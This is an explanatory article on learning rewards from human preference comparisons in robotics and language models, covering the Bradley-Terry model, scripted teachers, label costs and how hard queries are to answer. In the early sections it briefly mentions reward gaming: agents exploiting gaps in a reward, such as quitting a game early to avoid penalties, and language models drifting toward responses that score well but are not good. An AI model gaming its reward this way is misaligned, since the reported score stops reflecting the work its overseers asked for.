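# The cost of human preference labels in reinforcement learning, and why they are rarely reused across tasks

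## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent (a program that acts, such as the controller of a robot arm) on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A learning algorithm turns many such picks into a numerical score for behaviour, and the agent then practises to raise that score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two papers that appeared independently in 2011. It is now best known for its use in language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey also uses this term for learning from other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and ratings.

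The pair of clips is a query, and the person's recorded answer is a preference label. Every label takes somebody's time.

### Policies, rewards and tasks

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, the angles of a robot's joints and the position of the door in front of it), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted.

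A task is an environment together with a goal for the agent, expressed as a reward. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. Changing only the reward function therefore creates a new task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses a family of robot tasks in which the states and actions stay fixed while the reward, and sometimes the physics, varies.

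*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes two sets of instructions for people judging clips of the Atari racing game Enduro. One told them to favour clips in which the car passes as many others as it can. The other, for an "even mode", told them to favour clips in which the car stays level with the traffic. These are two different tasks, although the screen, controls and physics are identical.

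For many goals, nobody knows how to write down the reward. Hejna and Sadigh give the example of a robot that should open a door. If the designer rewards the robot only when the door is open, an untrained agent hardly ever earns the reward and has almost nothing to learn from. If the designer rewards progress instead, they must combine the angle of the door, the distance from hand to handle and whatever else matters into a single number. Agents are good at exploiting what such a number leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early to avoid penalties.

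A person who cannot write a reward function may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. They may not be able to demonstrate it, since few people can steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body. People can score clips on an absolute scale, but Christiano and colleagues found that they gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A person also cannot reward the agent by hand throughout training, which may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers therefore fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, to a comparatively small number of human answers.

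### The training loop

The loop that Christiano and colleagues set out in 2017 is still the template.

1. The agent acts. Its current policy, random at the start, runs in the environment, and the system stores what happens.
2. Software cuts segments out of the stored behaviour, each a short sequence of states and actions, and selects pairs of them. It may pick at random. It may also train several reward models on different samples of the labels and pick the pairs on which their predictions disagree most.
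3. A person watches each pair and answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or there is no telling. The system throws the last kind of answer away.
4. The system refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the reward model's output in place of a true reward. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

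In the 2017 system these steps ran in parallel, so the agent never waited for a person. The method saves human effort in step 5. People in those experiments judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

The reward changes during training because each refit of the reward model alters the scores, leaving the agent's earlier experience with outdated rewards. PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm from 2021, rescores all of the agent's past experience after each update of the reward model. The literature calls this "relabelling", though it requires only computation and involves no people.

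### From answers to a score

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over every time step of segment A, and R(B) likewise. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

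Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the current reward model gives A a summed reward of 2 and B a summed reward of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73.

Now the person answers. The usual measure of how badly the prediction fared is the cross-entropy loss, which for one query is

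loss = −[μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

where μ records the answer: 1 for the chosen segment and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the total loss over all labels as small as possible. The slope of the loss gives the direction and the strength of the push that each answer exerts on the two sums.

| Answer | Loss | Push on R(A), now 2 | Push on R(B), now 1 |
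|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | up, 0.27 | down, 0.27 |
| B is better | 1.31 | down, 0.73 | up, 0.73 |
| Equally good | 0.81 | down, 0.23 | up, 0.23 |

A label raises the score of the preferred segment and lowers that of the other, and the changes are larger the more the label contradicts the model's prediction. An answer that the model already predicted with near certainty changes the scores very little, although the person spent just as long on it. A wrong answer to an easy query moves the scores in the wrong direction by nearly as much as any label can. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95.

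Two features of the formula affect how the labels can be used later. First, it depends only on the difference between the two sums, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the language-model version. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 as sums of 2 and 1. The labels therefore fix no zero point, and a score of 5 from one reward model has no set relation to a score of 5 from another. Second, the formula uses only the sum of the rewards in each segment. If A wins because of one good moment in the middle, the label pushes up the reward of every time step in A by the same amount, including the dull ones. The reward model can learn which moments deserved the increase only from other comparisons, in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

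### The language-model version

For language models, the prompt is the state, the written response is the action, and the language model is the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the procedure for InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then compared responses to the same prompt, and the team used these comparisons to fit a reward model that gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

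The mathematics is simpler for language models because each run ends after a single response. There is no sum over time steps, and the scores of the two responses being compared go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. During reinforcement learning, an extra term penalises the model for drifting far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a model that drifts too far tends to find responses that score well but are not good.

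The labelling also differs. To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons from the same ranking are correlated, and when the team shuffled them all into one pool as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Label counts for language models can therefore look large if they count pairs instead of rankings. The loop of collecting comparisons and retraining also ran more slowly than in robotics. It can in principle repeat indefinitely, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from the fine-tuned starting model, and only some used responses from later policies.

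A task is new, in the sense used above, when responses are judged by a new standard. A new prompt hardly counts, since a single reward model scores answers to requests for stories, summaries and code. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same two responses to a dangerous request could get opposite labels under the two instructions.

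The reason for using comparisons with language models is the same as in robotics. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. They also cover direct preference optimisation, a later method that still needs preference labels but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

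### Scripted teachers

Much of the robotics evidence comes from experiments in which researchers replace the person with a program called a scripted teacher. The program has access to the true reward, adds it up over each of the two segments, and returns the segment with the larger total. The learning algorithm receives only these answers, not the reward itself.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, gives two reasons for using scripted teachers instead of people. Testing one candidate algorithm after another on real people takes too long. Also, because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the trained agent does, which is impossible when the goal exists only in someone's head. However, scripted teachers work only on tasks that already have a written reward, which are the tasks that least need preference labels.

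Kaufmann and colleagues report that many studies test new algorithms on simulated feedback. Hejna and Sadigh say that earlier methods with flexible reward models needed thousands to tens of thousands of queries, which they call far too onerous for people, but the labels they are counting are artificial. A program can answer fifty thousand queries overnight for the price of the electricity. Its label count measures how much information the algorithm used, and has to be converted into hours and wages to estimate the cost of human labels.

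The perfect scripted teacher is also unlike any person, so Lee and colleagues built versions with one flaw each:

- A noisy teacher picks at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. With true sums of 2 and 1 it would choose the better segment about 73% of the time.
- A mistaken teacher flips one answer in ten.
- A short-sighted teacher discounts what happened early in the clip, by a factor of 0.9 per time step.
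- A skipping teacher declines to answer when neither segment contains enough reward.
- An "equal" teacher calls a tie when the gap is small. *RIME* (2024), a paper on noisy labels, sets "small" at a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

It is unclear how closely any of these resembles a person. *B-Pref* notes that perhaps no single flaw models real behaviour exactly. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that existing methods did better with scripted answers than with human ones on some easy tasks, which suggests that scripted tests overstate how well the algorithms work. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the comparison methods did much worse on scripted labels than on human labels. Because the errors go in both directions, the number of scripted labels a task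 takes is not a safe lower bound on the number of human labels it would take.

### Two claims about preference labels

Robotics papers often complain that preference labels are costly to collect and hard to reuse. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) opens by saying that collecting many labels is time-consuming and costly, and that "the queried human preferences cannot be utilized for the new tasks". *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still opens with much the same two complaints but qualifies the second, saying that people must typically supply high-quality labels from scratch for each new task.

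One can check the first complaint by finding out how long an answer takes, what it costs and how many a task needs. Both papers go on to propose ways of carrying old labels over to new tasks, so the second complaint can't mean that reuse is impossible. It amounts to saying that one can't add the old labels unchanged to the new task's data and expect a sensible reward model. In the two versions of Enduro, for example, a label that prefers the clip with overtaking is correct if the car should pass everyone, but wrong if it should keep level with the other cars.

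Not every pair of tasks conflicts like that. Wang and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that people judging robot arms may consistently favour efficient movement and a stable grip, whatever the task, so part of what a label records could also apply to the next task.

Lambert names two main challenges with preference data for language models. The first is the cost and complexity of collecting it. The second is the need for on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses that the model in training, or a close relative, produced. On this account, labels can lose value when the model changes, even if the goal stays the same.

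## What one comparison costs in time and money

Simple arithmetic turns a number of labels into a bill:

total = F + N · k · (w · t / 3600) · (1 + m) / (1 − d)

F is the set-up cost of writing the guidelines, finding and training the people who compare, and building the screen they use. N is the number of usable comparisons the buyer wants, and k is the number of people who judge each one. A person spends t seconds on a comparison and earns w an hour, so the wage for one answer is w · t / 3600. The overhead m covers supervision, payroll and, if a company supplies the labour, that company's margin. With m = 0.5, the buyer pays an extra 50% on top of wages. The share of paid answers that the buyer discards is d. At d = 0.2, a buyer who wants 10,000 labels has to pay for 12,500, so the formula divides by 1 − d.

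In real experiments, a comparison took 5 seconds for clips of simulated robots and video games, and 419 seconds for long written answers. With one person on each comparison, at an illustrative $20 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would take about 14 hours and cost about $280 for the clips, and would take about 1,160 hours and cost about $23,300 for the written answers. These figures exclude set-up, overhead and waste.

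A real buyer would pay more than wages alone. If overhead adds half the wages and a fifth of the paid work is wasted, the total is 1.5 / 0.8, or 1.875, times the wages, which raises the two bills to about $520 and $43,600. Having three people judge each comparison to catch mistakes would triple both bills.

Everything in the formula except F grows in proportion to N, so F makes up a larger share of the cost of small or quick jobs. A few days of an engineer's time on the labelling screen would cost more than the $280 of wages. The screen can be reused for the next task, but whenever the goal changes, somebody has to write new guidelines and teach them to the annotators (the people who label). A new task therefore repeats part of F and also requires new comparisons.

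### Seconds for a robot clip

In a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared clips that lasted one to two seconds. The average answer took 3 to 5 seconds. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, or $10 to $100 at $20 an hour. The 700 answers behind each simulated-robot result took less than an hour. About an hour was also enough to teach behaviours for which nobody had a reward function, such as a backflip.

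The agents in those experiments are long out of date, but the time needed to watch a two-second clip has not changed, and viewing time sets a minimum for t. If people need ten-second clips to judge a task, someone who watches the two clips one after the other spends 20 seconds before answering, and 10,000 comparisons cost at least $1,100 instead of $280.

Shorter clips take less time to compare. In studies from 2012 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of an agent. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. They also tried single states. People judged clips nearly as fast as single states, and the clip comparisons helped the reward model much more.

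If one person replaced a scripted teacher and answered 50,000 queries at 5 seconds each, the work would take about 69 hours and cost about $1,400 in wages. Hejna and Sadigh called query counts of that order far too onerous for people, and a researcher who labels their own data would indeed find it onerous to watch a simulated robot for nearly two working weeks. The wages are still small next to an engineer's salary. When robotics papers call labels costly, the main constraint is mostly a person's time and patience, at least while the clips are short and anyone can judge them.

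### Minutes for a written answer

Comparing text takes longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI labelled data for a family of reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and the team estimated its cost at $0.10 to $0.70. Over nine months, that pace gives roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, which would have cost about $8,000 to $80,000.

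The upper price of $0.70 looks low for a comparison that takes five minutes. At $20 an hour, five minutes' work would cost $1.67, while $0.70 for five minutes works out to $8.40 an hour. The price may be low partly because several of the paper's authors labelled data without pay to speed things up. The team also made the work easier by giving priority to pairs with a fairly objective answer, having language models check many of those in batches beforehand, and dropping a pair if the annotator could not tell which response was better. A buyer who wanted labels on matters of taste, from people who all expected wages, should expect to pay more than $0.70 for the slow ones.

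The same project tested whether more careful labelling is worth its price. Annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 points on a group of benchmarks.

| What the annotators had to work with | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the pair, written by a language model, with a guideline for judging it | 1.1 |
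| Also search engines, language models and other tools, under a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another, so the gain of 0.4 from bare judgements may be noise. The gain of 3.2 is well outside that range. Looking up a fact or running a program takes longer than giving a quick verdict, so a buyer who kept t low here would have bought labels of little value.

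Two other prices fall in the same range. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a 2024 study that paid $0.67 per preference label through Google Cloud's annotation service. At $20 an hour with no margin, that buys two minutes of work. The paper also cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1 for a human-written example. On these figures, choosing between two responses costs about as much as writing one, though it may be easier. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter paid about a tenth of a cent for a language model's label on a maths answer.

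In a guide to budgeting, Liu and colleagues assume that a carefully checked human label costs $0.50. At that price, 100,000 labels would use up a $50,000 budget. They suggest buying only 50,000 human labels and spending the other $25,000 on machine labels guided by the human ones.

### Getting more out of one reading

The 419 seconds come from an experiment in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025), which tested whether annotators could supply more than a single verdict per comparison. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and a small language model wrote two answers to each question. Annotators read the question, skimmed the source document, and read both answers carefully.

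They then chose the better answer, as usual, but also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". The researchers had to build this list before the labelling began. In a pilot, three annotators commented on 100 answers in their own words, and the researchers sorted the comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one.

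A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average, and the full procedure took 455, or 9% more. Most of the time seems to have gone on reading and deciding, so writing down the reasons added little. Both averages leave out unusually long or short times to exclude breaks and distractions. An employer who pays by the hour also pays for breaks, so the billed time would be longer.

Each disliked passage then became a training pair. The language model rewrote its answer one disliked passage at a time, and the researchers treated each new version as better than the one before. Answers had 4.7 disliked passages on average, so one sitting with two answers yielded about 10.4 pairs, counting the original comparison. Each pair took 44 seconds of human time. By the formula, 10,000 training pairs would cost about $2,400 at $20 an hour, compared with $23,300 for plain comparisons.

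The tenfold saving holds only if all pairs are equally useful, and CH-Wang and colleagues warn against just counting pairs. No person compared the successive versions of an answer, so each pair is labeled on the assumption that the rewrite fixed what the annotator disliked and broke nothing else. Versions of the same answer also overlap heavily, much like comparisons from a single ranking.

The team had human judges compare the finished models' answers to 40 new questions, then converted the results into Elo ratings. This test can separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of their kind.

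| Training data | Number of pairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Rewrites, cut down to the same number | 277 | 1620 |
| All rewrites | 1,303 | 1634 |

Rewrites gained 155 points over the same number of plain comparisons. Using nearly five times as many rewrites added only 14 more points, a difference that could be due to chance. So almost all of the benefit came from pairs in which one version clearly improved on the other. The test was small, and the 95% interval for the gap between plain comparisons and the best model runs from 4 to 247 points. It also used a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Still, an annotator who has already spent seven minutes reading can provide something better than a single verdict for another 36 seconds' pay.

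### Long answers and expert subjects

The time t for text depends first on its length. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, two answers of 400 words each take 200 seconds to read once, not counting the time spent deciding which is better. A careful annotator has to read both to the end, because one wrong figure there may determine which is better. If the answers draw on a source document, the annotator has to know that document too.

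Expert subjects also increase the time t. A reader can tell in seconds whether a joke is funny, but judging a proof means following each step, and judging a program may mean running it. Expertise raises the wage w as well, because few people can check a proof in advanced mathematics or a treatment plan, and those who can have other well-paid work. Questions that need an expert also tend to get long, technical answers, so t and w, which the formula multiplies, rise together.

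The table shows the wages for 10,000 comparisons, each judged by one person, and excludes other costs. It uses the times above and two illustrative rates, the earlier $20 an hour and $100 an hour for an expert.

| Kind of comparison | Seconds | At $20 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips, Christiano and colleagues | 5 | $280 | $1,400 |
| Text, the quickest pairs in Skywork's data | 10 | $560 | $2,800 |
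| Text, the slowest pairs in Skywork's data | 300 | $16,700 | $83,300 |
| Long answers about a document, CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 | $23,300 | $116,400 |

Comparing long answers at the expert wage costs about 420 times as much as comparing short clips at the ordinary wage. In the hour it took to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a person could complete fewer than nine comparisons of long answers. The estimate in the last row is probably still too low for experts, because the 419 seconds comes from people who judged answers about reviews and news stories as well as research papers, and an expert verifying a derivation may need far longer.

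Language-model developers moved along this table as their models improved. Fortune (2024) quoted Matt Shumer, head of the start-up Otherside AI, as saying that data at the level of a middle-school pupil had once been good enough, but that developers had since come to need high-school, college and finally expert level. Any adult can label a model's answers while its mistakes are obvious, but once those mistakes are gone, most adults cannot judge the comparisons that could still improve the model.

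Liu and colleagues ran into this limit. Only a specialist could label some of their pairs, and they concluded that language models equipped with tools were the only practical alternative to expensive expert services. That choice keeps w down and means their range of $0.10 to $0.70 includes little or no expert labour.

Alex Ratner, whose company Snorkel AI sells data-labelling services, told Fortune that customers have to relabel data to keep it up to date, and that labelling and other data work can cost companies millions of dollars and take up 80% of their time and AI budget. Ratner has a commercial interest in stressing the size of the problem, and his 80% figure covers much more than preference labels.

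### Labour against computing

For small language models, labour costs far more than computing. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples in about an hour, training only a small set of added weights on a rented processor that cost about $1.75 an hour. Computing thus cost about $0.000175 per example ($1.75 divided by 10,000), although the paper prints $0.00001. At $0.67 each, 10,000 human preference labels would cost $6,700, nearly 4,000 times as much as the computing.

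This comparison somewhat understates the cost of computing. The timed run used worked maths examples, not preference pairs, and it involved no reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate many new answers. But even if a full training run cost a hundred times as much, the labels would still cost nearly forty times more than the computing.

This ratio need not hold for the largest models. Computing costs rise with the size of the model, but the time a person takes to read an answer does not. Labour should therefore shrink as a share of the total unless a laboratory buys more labels or harder ones. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that labour still costs more than computing. They cite the rapid growth of Scale AI, a large labelling company, which took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in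 2025, according to a Bloomberg report they quote.

In an interview introduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, Manu Sharma, the head of Labelbox, a competing vendor, says every leading Western laboratory spends over $1 billion a year on training data. He sells such data, and nobody outside the laboratories can check the figure.

Both claims cover human data of every kind, including example answers and the problems with program-checkable solutions that laboratories use to train reasoning models without preference labels. The interview's introduction describes current data work as having moved far beyond simple labelling and preference judgements. Lambert reports that much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and difficult tasks, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and machine preference labels the latest models use. Large data budgets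 therefore show that skilled human work is expensive, but not how much a laboratory spends on comparisons.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates that paying people to produce the training data of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. This estimate has little to do with preference labels, which somebody actually commissions and pays for. It covers the books, web pages and code that the models learned from, which developers mostly did not pay for, and it supports an argument about what writers deserve.

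### Buying from a vendor, and why few prices are public

Large buyers usually contract with a company that hires the annotators, which changes F, m and d. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and treats one worth about $500,000 as small. A 419-second judgement at $20 an hour costs $2.33 in wages, so $500,000 would buy about 215,000 comparisons if wages were the only cost, or about 115,000 with the overhead and waste assumed earlier.

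Setting up a project with a vendor takes more work than with a handful of contractors. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The buyer also needs working training software and tests before the first delivery, in order to tell the vendor in time what is wrong with the labels. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers will probably throw out a larger share of those batches than of later ones. If the first two of six equal batches were useless, the discarded share d would be one third and each remaining label would cost 50% more.

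A first-time buyer may see no improvement from the labels by the fourth or fifth week, while the contract obliges the team to keep collecting them. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. He also notes that buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so expert labour requires planning and adds delay, as well as commanding a higher wage.

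Preference labels have no list price because terms depend on the buyer. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. When labour is short, they favour customers with large budgets and well-known names, and a newcomer may have to wait. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the data openly. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.

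Raghavendra and colleagues also lacked price data when they tried to estimate the cost of their comparison of training methods. Developers of leading models usually do not disclose what they pay for human labels, and most open datasets come without cost estimates, so the researchers measured most of their budgets in numbers of examples instead of dollars.

Published prices come mostly from open or academic projects, which tend to use ordinary annotators, choose pairs that are quick to judge, and sometimes rely on unpaid labeling by their own authors. A team that works this way can expect to pay about $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. A laboratory probably pays much more for an expert to compare two long technical answers.

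## Why comparisons are hard to answer, and how errors add to the cost

People skip some comparisons, misjudge others and disagree about many of the rest, so a usable preference label costs more than a single answer. The difference depends on which comparisons the system presents and why people disagree.

### What the person has to do

To compare two robot clips, a person watches both, remembers the first while watching the second, decides which features of the movement matter, and gives an answer. Early in training, the robot may fail in both clips, leaving no reason to prefer either. Hejna and Sadigh point out that when a robot has to grasp a block and then move it, people can't give feedback on the moving until the robot has learned to grasp.

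Long written answers are harder to compare. The annotators who worked with CH-Wang and colleagues typically had to weigh about nine passages they disliked and one they liked, spread over two long texts, and then give one verdict. The researchers add that one response is rarely better than the other in every respect.

In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the RLHF textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the qualities that a reward model reduces to one number. Lambert also warns that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, and can be circular when the options are complex. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

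The design of the labelling interface also affects the answers. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response even when they had no preference. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, let people choose a tie.

In Hejna and Sadigh's experiments, one expert user answered queries to train four policies in parallel on each of four simulated tasks. Steering a point to a goal took 144 queries in about 22 minutes, and closing a door took 400 queries in about an hour. Across the four tasks, the sessions averaged 9 to 11 seconds per query, including time spent waiting for the policies to train. Christiano and colleagues had measured 3 to 5 seconds per query, but because the longer times include waiting, the difference is weak evidence about which queries were harder.

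### Informative queries and answerable queries

To learn as much as possible from each label, many algorithms ask the person about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

Selecting queries by model disagreement works with a scripted teacher, which detects a difference of any size. When Hejna and Sadigh tried it with a real user, the selected queries "often look identical to humans". Late in one run of a window-closing task, the system offered two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. A neural network can probably give quite different scores to clips that differ by only a few degrees in one joint. The selection rule measures how much the models disagree, without estimating whether a viewer can see the difference.

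Hejna and Sadigh made three changes:

- The user could skip a query.
- The system chose more queries at random. On the two robot-arm tasks, the first half of all queries were random.
- The policies trained for longer between labelling sessions, to gather more data on the behaviour that the current reward model favoured.

With these changes, the user did not skip often. Skips counted towards the query budget. Any estimate of cost should include them, because the person has already spent time watching, and in the cost formula they raise the discarded share d. Selecting queries at random may sacrifice little, since in the same team's tests with scripted teachers, selecting them by disagreement clearly helped on opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks.

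The user also found queries on the robot-arm tasks easier to answer when the reward model had been pre-trained on earlier tasks. That model guided the arm towards objects early on, so a query might show a closed window next to an open one. On the simpler task of reaching for a target, pre-training made no significant difference to how hard the queries were.

People make more mistakes when the options they compare are more similar. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports experiments in which people watched pairs of clips with known total rewards and picked the one that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. The smaller the difference in reward, the less often their answers matched the order of the rewards. The paper adds that selecting "informative" queries can make the problem particularly severe.

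Clips can also look different and still be hard to choose between. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) observe in *DAPPER*, a study of four-legged robots, that people struggle when both clips are equally bad or equally good. A robot that falls left and one that falls right are easy to tell apart, but someone who wants a robot to walk may have no preference between them. Picking pairs that look different therefore solves only part of the problem.

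When two clips seem nearly equal and the interface has no option to declare a tie or skip, the person has to guess. *PB²* (2025) simulates this with a scripted teacher that answers at random whenever the total rewards of two clips are within a set fraction of each other. An algorithm that does well with a perfect teacher may do worse with this one if it keeps asking about near-ties.

### Asking easier questions

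Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, traced some of the trouble to volume removal, a popular method that selects the query expected to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Suppose a robot needs to learn how fast a user wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Under this method, the robot splits the range in half by asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, a question almost nobody could answer reliably.

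They also proved that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under this rule. Every candidate reward predicts a fifty-fifty answer to such a pair, so the rule counts either answer as removing half of the possibilities. The rule works in practice only because the search usually stops at another query before it finds this useless one.

Their replacement is information gain, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The gain from a query is

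gain = uncertainty about the person's answer − uncertainty that would remain if the system knew exactly what the person wanted

The information gained from a comparison is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely to be the true one. If the person is equally likely to pick either clip under both rewards, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the person would certainly pick the first clip under one reward and the second clip under the other, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is zero, so the gain is 1 bit. The person also finds this question easy, whichever reward is true.

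Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In both simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the system had learned from the information-gain questions. Thirty questions is too few to reveal much about fatigue, which could matter more to someone who labels all day.

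The team also subtracts a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, from each query's gain, and stops asking when no remaining query's gain exceeds its cost. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth. In simulations, adding an "About Equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers under both rules.

The method has two limits. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that researchers chose in advance, and Hejna and Sadigh argue that such rewards are too simple for realistic robot tasks. It also relies on a formula for how people choose to calculate a person's uncertainty, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the formula predicts a confident answer where the person sees no difference, the method will still select the query.

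Kadokawa and colleagues estimate the difficulty from people's answers instead. They train a second model, a discriminator, on the queries that people have called indistinguishable, and use it to favour pairs that people can probably judge. They also train a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and pair clips from different policies, because successive versions of one policy tend to behave alike. The new policy is rewarded both for behaving as people prefer and for being easy to distinguish from the old ones, with 60% of the reward coming from the discriminator. Their method needed fewer queries than earlier methods, especially when queries were hard to judge.

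Saving human time requires more computing. With the published settings, each new policy trains for about 4.9 million simulated steps, and the system then issues only ten queries. That trade is reasonable in a fast simulator but would be much less attractive on a physical robot, which can't run 128 copies of itself at once.

### Response time as a measure of strength

Easy questions also have a drawback, because when nearly everyone gives the same answer, the answers show which option is better but not by how much. Response times may provide that information, since people tend to decide quickly when their preference is strong.

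Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a standard psychological account of choice, the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that drifts towards the better option at a rate u, the difference in value, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the total reaches a or −a. A cautious person has a larger a, and so decides more slowly and more consistently. The model gives

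P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)), and average decision time = (a / u) · tanh(au)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a scaling factor. With a set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the two formulas give these values:

| Difference in value, u | Chance of choosing the first option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
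| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because a dissenting answer occurs only about once in 56 trials in one case and once in 3,000 in the other. But the average decision time in the second case is half that in the first. Li and colleagues code the choices as 1 and −1 and divide the average choice by the average time, which recovers u / a.

The researchers fitted the model to three datasets of human choices and response times, then used the fitted settings to simulate people. The learning algorithm had to find the option a simulated person liked best within a fixed amount of that person's time. It made fewer errors when it used response times, which helped most on queries with strong preferences and added little on weak ones. Without response times, choices carry the most information when preferences are weak, but seeking out such queries did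 worse than ignoring preference strength. Those queries also take the longest to answer, so fewer fit within the time limit.

This evidence suggests that a system loses less information when it asks easy questions if it also records response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes these times as essentially free to collect, and offers a training method that avoids bias from small errors in the model of response times. But Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, and a slow answer may only mean that the worker was distracted.

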